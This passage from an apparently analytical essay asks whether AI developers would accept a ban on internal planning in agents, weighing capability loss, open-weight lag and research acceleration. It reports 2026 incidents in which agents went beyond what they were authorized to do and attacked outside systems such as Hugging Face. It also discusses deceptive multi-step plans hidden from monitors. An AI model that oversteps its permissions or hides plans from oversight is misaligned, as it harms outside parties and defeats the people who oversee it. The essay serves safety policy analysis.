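OpenAI describes its own research in much the same way. Researchers have to design an improvement, build the infrastructure to test it, catch bugs and add the winning ideas to a training run, and a failure at any step can hold back the whole process. The company expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate as the rest are automated.

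Such steps can be short. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* observes that AI's time horizon varies by many orders of magnitude between kinds of task, so AI may remain unable to do some tasks that take people much less than an hour while it completes others that take much longer.

Under the O-ring model, the ban sacrifices little if people will do the weak steps anyway, because a restricted system does nearly as well on the rest. It sacrifices more if the weak step is a choice that depends on foresight and that an unrestricted system could learn to make well. A restricted system that made this one choice badly would lose much of the project's value, even though the choice took only minutes. The loss would then depend on how much value rests on such choices, which cannot be inferred from the project's length.

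### How large the share would have to be

The third premise needs a threshold, since some valuable work will always be long and some short. Suppose a developer's revenue comes partly from one-hour tasks and partly from ten-hour tasks that nobody checks along the way. The ban again halves a horizon of ten hours, and revenue falls in proportion to success. In the half-life model, the developer loses 7% of its revenue from the short tasks and 50% of its revenue from the long ones. On the logistic curve with *b* = 1, it loses 8% and 33%. The share of revenue that must come from long tasks to produce a given overall loss is

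share = (overall loss − loss on short tasks) / (loss on long tasks − loss on short tasks).

| Overall loss | Share needed, half-life model | Share needed, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 25% | 42% | 67% |
| 40% | 77% | impossible |

If a developer would drop the ban over a 10% loss, long unsupervised tasks need to bring in only about a twelfth of its revenue. Some companies may already earn that share from them. If the developer would drop the ban only over a 25% loss, the share has to be between two fifths and two thirds. That seems unlikely, because programming agents usually stop within a minute and researchers intervene in most of the long tasks that succeed.

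The threshold would be lower if the ban cut the horizon by more than half, but no experiment has measured how much the ban shortens it. If companies want success rates above 90%, though, they will let agents work unsupervised only on tasks about a tenth as long as the 50% horizon, where the ban costs just 7 or 8% of revenue. The premise therefore holds only if companies give agents long tasks that the agents still often fail, without checking the work along the way.

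## How large a penalty developers would tolerate

The fourth premise of the argument against the ban is that developers will not accept a capability penalty that keeps growing. A developer's tolerance is the largest penalty it accepts, given its rivals, the rules it works under and the harm it expects to avoid. No developer seems to have adopted the ban, so nobody can observe tolerance for it directly. But developers already pay for other safety measures, and several companies stay in business with AI systems that are months behind the best.

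### A safety tax that varies with capability

A safety tax is what a developer gives up to make a technology safe. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) treats this tax as varying with the technology's capability. Each level of capability *C* has a level of safety *S* needed to avert the danger. If *C* and *S* are total spending, the tax is *S*/*C*. A developer that has spent $100 million on capabilities and needs $10 million of safety work faces a 10% tax.

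Some problems have a lasting solution. Builders who have learned to use fire-resistant materials can protect much larger buildings in the same way, so the tax falls as the technology grows. In computer security, by contrast, advances in the underlying systems keep opening new lines of attack, so defenders have to keep spending. Many problems combine the two. Cotton-Barratt expects that the tax will typically rise to a peak and then settle at a lower level, and he thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. A developer that abandons a ban on internal planning at the peak never reaches the period when the tax is lower, so a ban could fail even if developers would tolerate its average penalty.

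The ban lowers performance. By the earlier conversion of lag into computation, a system four months behind needs about 2.2 times as much training computation to catch up, a penalty of roughly 120%. The penalties that developers are known to accept look smaller. According to *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian article, OpenAI says that monitoring can use about 20% as much computation as running the monitored models. OpenAI also reports that its safety and alignment staff documented 77% more workweeks in September than in January. These penalties fall on different budgets, so they do not add up to a single rate, but neither comes close to doubling the cost of a training run.

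Safety is also a matter of degree. *Safety tax functions* replaces the single curve with a set of contours, each showing the spending needed to keep risk at a given level. A developer that finds the full ban too expensive could therefore accept more risk and choose a weaker version, such as one that restricts only agents with access to sensitive systems.

### Four months behind

If the best time horizon doubles every four months, a ban that halves the horizon puts a restricted system four months behind. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about that far behind the leading closed models in May 2026. Their lag had averaged four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

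Open-weight models have many users despite this lag. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's growth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that in August open models processed more than half of the text passing through Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, up from 13% in April. Yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the money spent there. Developers can evidently find users for a system four months behind, but they have to charge much less.

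A restricted system might attract fewer customers than an open-weight one equally far behind the best models. Customers may accept weaker performance from open models because they can download and modify them. A restricted system would instead offer safety, and much of that benefit would go to other people. Anthropic's customers also move quickly to new models. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News, although some of that may reflect Anthropic replacing its old models.

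The two lags are only roughly comparable, because Epoch's index covers a broader range of subjects than METR's software tasks and the lag differs between subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot easily train for, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

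Even on a single index, the gap in months may not match the gap in points. Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year, so gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months, not four. One reason is that a lag in months is usually the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score, which ignores how much the best closed models have improved since. In June, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

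In Naam's relation between the index and METR's tasks, the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. The 8-point gap between open-weight models and the leaders therefore corresponds to a threefold difference in horizon. A ban that halved the horizon would be a slightly smaller setback than that gap.

A tenfold reduction amounts to 3.3 doublings, or a lag of about 13 months, and to roughly 17 points on Epoch's index. A leading developer that accepted it would fall about nine months behind models that anyone can download. The company could perhaps keep customers who must have a restricted system, but it would have little to offer anyone else. If the ban applies to only one company, that company would probably tolerate much less than a tenfold reduction.

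### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

For its November report, OpenAI asked research staff what they would trade to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing resources or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives the number of respondents as 101. Usage also suggests that users value the agents highly. At list prices, the heaviest tenth of users each consumed at least $23,000 worth of agent time a day in October, about twice as much as in September.

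These answers suggest that a company would suffer badly if its researchers had to work without agents. The ban, however, would only leave researchers with weaker agents, and nobody asked what they would give up to avoid that. The answers were also hypothetical, and staff who had actually lost 40% of their colleagues might have answered differently.

How much researchers would lose with restricted agents depends on what they use the agents for. Specialists consulted by OpenAI said that most of the main ideas behind its recent models still came from people, though some who work on pretraining developed ideas with an agent. The staff also think they are better than AI at choosing promising directions. If people plan ahead and agents mostly write code and run experiments, agents without internal search might keep much of their value. One specialist was not at all sure that the human advantage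 would last.

### When weaker agents slow down research

If AI speeds up AI research, a small penalty could compound. A company with weaker agents would improve its next system more slowly, and that system would then be less helpful for research. The ban would therefore widen the gap between companies even if it reduced every system's performance by the same percentage.

METR's investigation of Anthropic is the best evidence on how strong this effect is. In the report, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR estimates that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate has the wider range of 1.3 to 3 given earlier. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but stresses that this share is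 very uncertain.

A simple calculation shows what these numbers could mean for the ban. Suppose an unrestricted company improves its systems *s* times as fast as it used to, and a share *a* of the speed-up comes from AI. A restricted company is otherwise identical, but its agents provide only a fraction *k* of that help. Each year it falls further behind by

extra lag in months = 12 × (1 − k) × a × (s − 1) / s.

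The table uses METR's 80% for *a*. The first row uses Toby Ord's estimate of the speed-up, which is lower, and the last row uses the top of METR's wider range.

| Speed compared with the old pace | Restricted agents give 90% of the help | 50% of the help | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.3 months a year | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 times | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 3 times | 0.6 | 3.2 | 6.4 |

Under the middle estimate, if restricted agents give half the help, a four-month lag grows to more than six months after one year and more than eight after two. If they give 90% of the help, the lag grows by only about two weeks a year. The table also holds the speeds constant, so the lag would grow more quickly if faster progress led to still faster progress.

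Two considerations favor the smaller numbers. First, Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions, although METR sees signs that this will change soon. In a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez quoted one researcher who described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." This kind of trial and error needs little look-ahead from the agent. Second, companies that fall behind can learn from the leaders. Developers of open-weight models have stayed within a few months of the frontier, which would be hard to explain if every lag compounded quickly and nothing helped those behind catch up. The comparison is imperfect because their agents are not banned from planning internally.

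The speed-up is also in dispute. Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-time jump. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speed-up of 1.4 from the same scores. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and its result held up under most changes in method and benchmarks. But Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, so the company may partly have been catching up. METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

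AI's share of the speed-up is even harder to establish. The acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits METR's explanation. Rodriguez notes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that METR does not think these explain why it has lasted. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because individual output is not the same as a company's progress. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) similarly found that a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about overall risk.

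Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In The Indian Express, co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, replies to Ord that the test scores were the part METR could publish, not its main reason for the conclusion. If so, readers must trust METR's judgment on evidence they cannot see.

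### Pauses, and a weaker promise

Developers sometimes accept a penalty, especially after something has gone wrong. In 2026, AI agents working for long periods went beyond what their developers had authorized and attacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement-learning work while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company later shelved a planned release.

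The shelved release is the stronger evidence, since OpenAI gave up sales of a product it had already paid to develop. But a pause or delay is temporary, while the ban would impose a penalty on every new model. OpenAI also responded with tighter isolation and monitoring, which don't reduce the model's abilities. By November, its staff were already discussing the ideas behind a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The episode shows that a visible incident can raise a developer's tolerance for a while, but it is weaker evidence that developers would accept a permanent restriction to guard against a danger nobody has yet seen.

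Some company leaders say they want to go slower. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar appeal in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed.

Anthropic's conduct suggests a lower tolerance than these statements do. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This suggests that the company would tolerate a delay about as long as its lead. A developer six months ahead could accept a four-month penalty and stay in front, but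 one that was level with its rivals could not accept any. Leads at the frontier are short, and Hürriyet Daily News observes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top for long.

Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering supports the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not unilaterally slow frontier AI development, and that it will lose to its rivals unless AI does more of the work of building AI. Anthropic also warns investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to less constrained competitors. A prospectus must list potential risks to the business, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic would abandon those measures.

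Large fixed costs further reduce the penalty a developer would tolerate. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and has $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A company with such commitments has to pay them even if a weaker product sells less, so it has to keep growing quickly. Anthropic released two new versions of its leading model the day before it published these figures.

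Anthropic had committed to stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal AI development by the time AI let it make two years of research progress in one. In its August risk report, it said it had not reached that point. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes METR's view that the public version of the report understated the acceleration. In a later filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had reached that point, and said only that it was evaluating the implications. What it does next will be better evidence of how large a penalty it would tolerate than its promises are, because the promised measures are expensive and it now has a strong reason not to slow down.

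### Whether the harm grows with the task too

Developers may tolerate a penalty that grows with task length if the harm avoided grows too. Longer tasks are likely to be more dangerous. An agent that works alone for a week has more opportunities to do damage before anyone checks than one that stops after a minute, and it may also collect passwords and access rights. A deceptive plan that needs many steps to succeed also fits more easily into a week's work than into a short answer, which is part of why Cohen and colleagues want to prohibit long-term planners in particular.

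But harm that grows only in proportion to task length may not be enough to justify the ban on long tasks. Suppose customers pay $100 for each hour's worth of work, and only if the whole task succeeds. Suppose also that success follows the half-life model, and the ban cuts the system's 50% success horizon from ten hours to five. The developer then loses about $6 in expected revenue on a one-hour task and $250 on a ten-hour task, about 40 times as much. If the risk of serious harm is the same in every hour and the ban removes half of it, the ban prevents only about ten times as much harm on the longer task. The developer therefore gives up about four times as much revenue for the same reduction in harm, unless each hour of the longer task is also about four times as dangerous.

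The result changes if horizons grow with the tasks. With horizons of 100 and 50 hours, a ten-hour task loses about $62, ten times the loss on the earlier one-hour task. The cost and benefit of the ban then rise together, so a developer that found it worthwhile on short tasks would still find it worthwhile on long ones.

The ban might also not prevent much of the harm. The agents in the 2026 incidents could write out plans and use tools, and a restricted agent could do the same. People can read written plans, but only if a person or program is monitoring them. The ban would help most against plans hidden inside the network, which are probably short. Harm may depend less on how long an agent runs than on which systems it can access, since an agent with access to a power grid could do great damage in a minute.

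A developer also counts only the harm it expects to bear. When agents attack another company, that company and its customers suffer much of the damage. The developer loses some reputation and may face lawsuits or new regulation. If it bears a tenth of the expected harm, it will reject a ban that costs it $2 million and prevents $10 million in damage. If it were liable for all the damage, it would tolerate a more costly ban.

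### One company's restraint and a rule for all

A company that adopts the ban alone will have less capable systems and may lose customers to rivals that haven't adopted it. Applying the same rule to every company would remove most of the competitive disadvantage, though the systems would still be less capable. If the horizon doubles every four months, a fourfold reduction would delay every company's systems by eight months. This is presumably why companies that will not slow down alone can sincerely support a slowdown for everybody.

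The open-weight lag limits how large a penalty a national rule can impose. If a country imposed a ban that halved the horizon, and developers elsewhere continued to publish unrestricted models, its best systems would be about level with models that anyone could download. If the ban cut the horizon tenfold, its systems would be far behind, and many users would switch to the unrestricted models. The country's companies would then lose customers, and much of the danger would remain. A broader agreement would avoid this, but it would have to include the developers of open-weight models, and nobody can withdraw the models they have already released.

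A ban on internal planning would also be difficult to enforce, because it is harder to verify that a network contains no internal search than that a company has stopped a training run. A company that suspected its rivals of cheating would have almost as much reason to drop the ban as one whose rivals had never agreed to it. Companies would gain more by cheating if the penalty were larger, so the penalty developers would tolerate under a common rule depends partly on how well inspectors can detect internal search.
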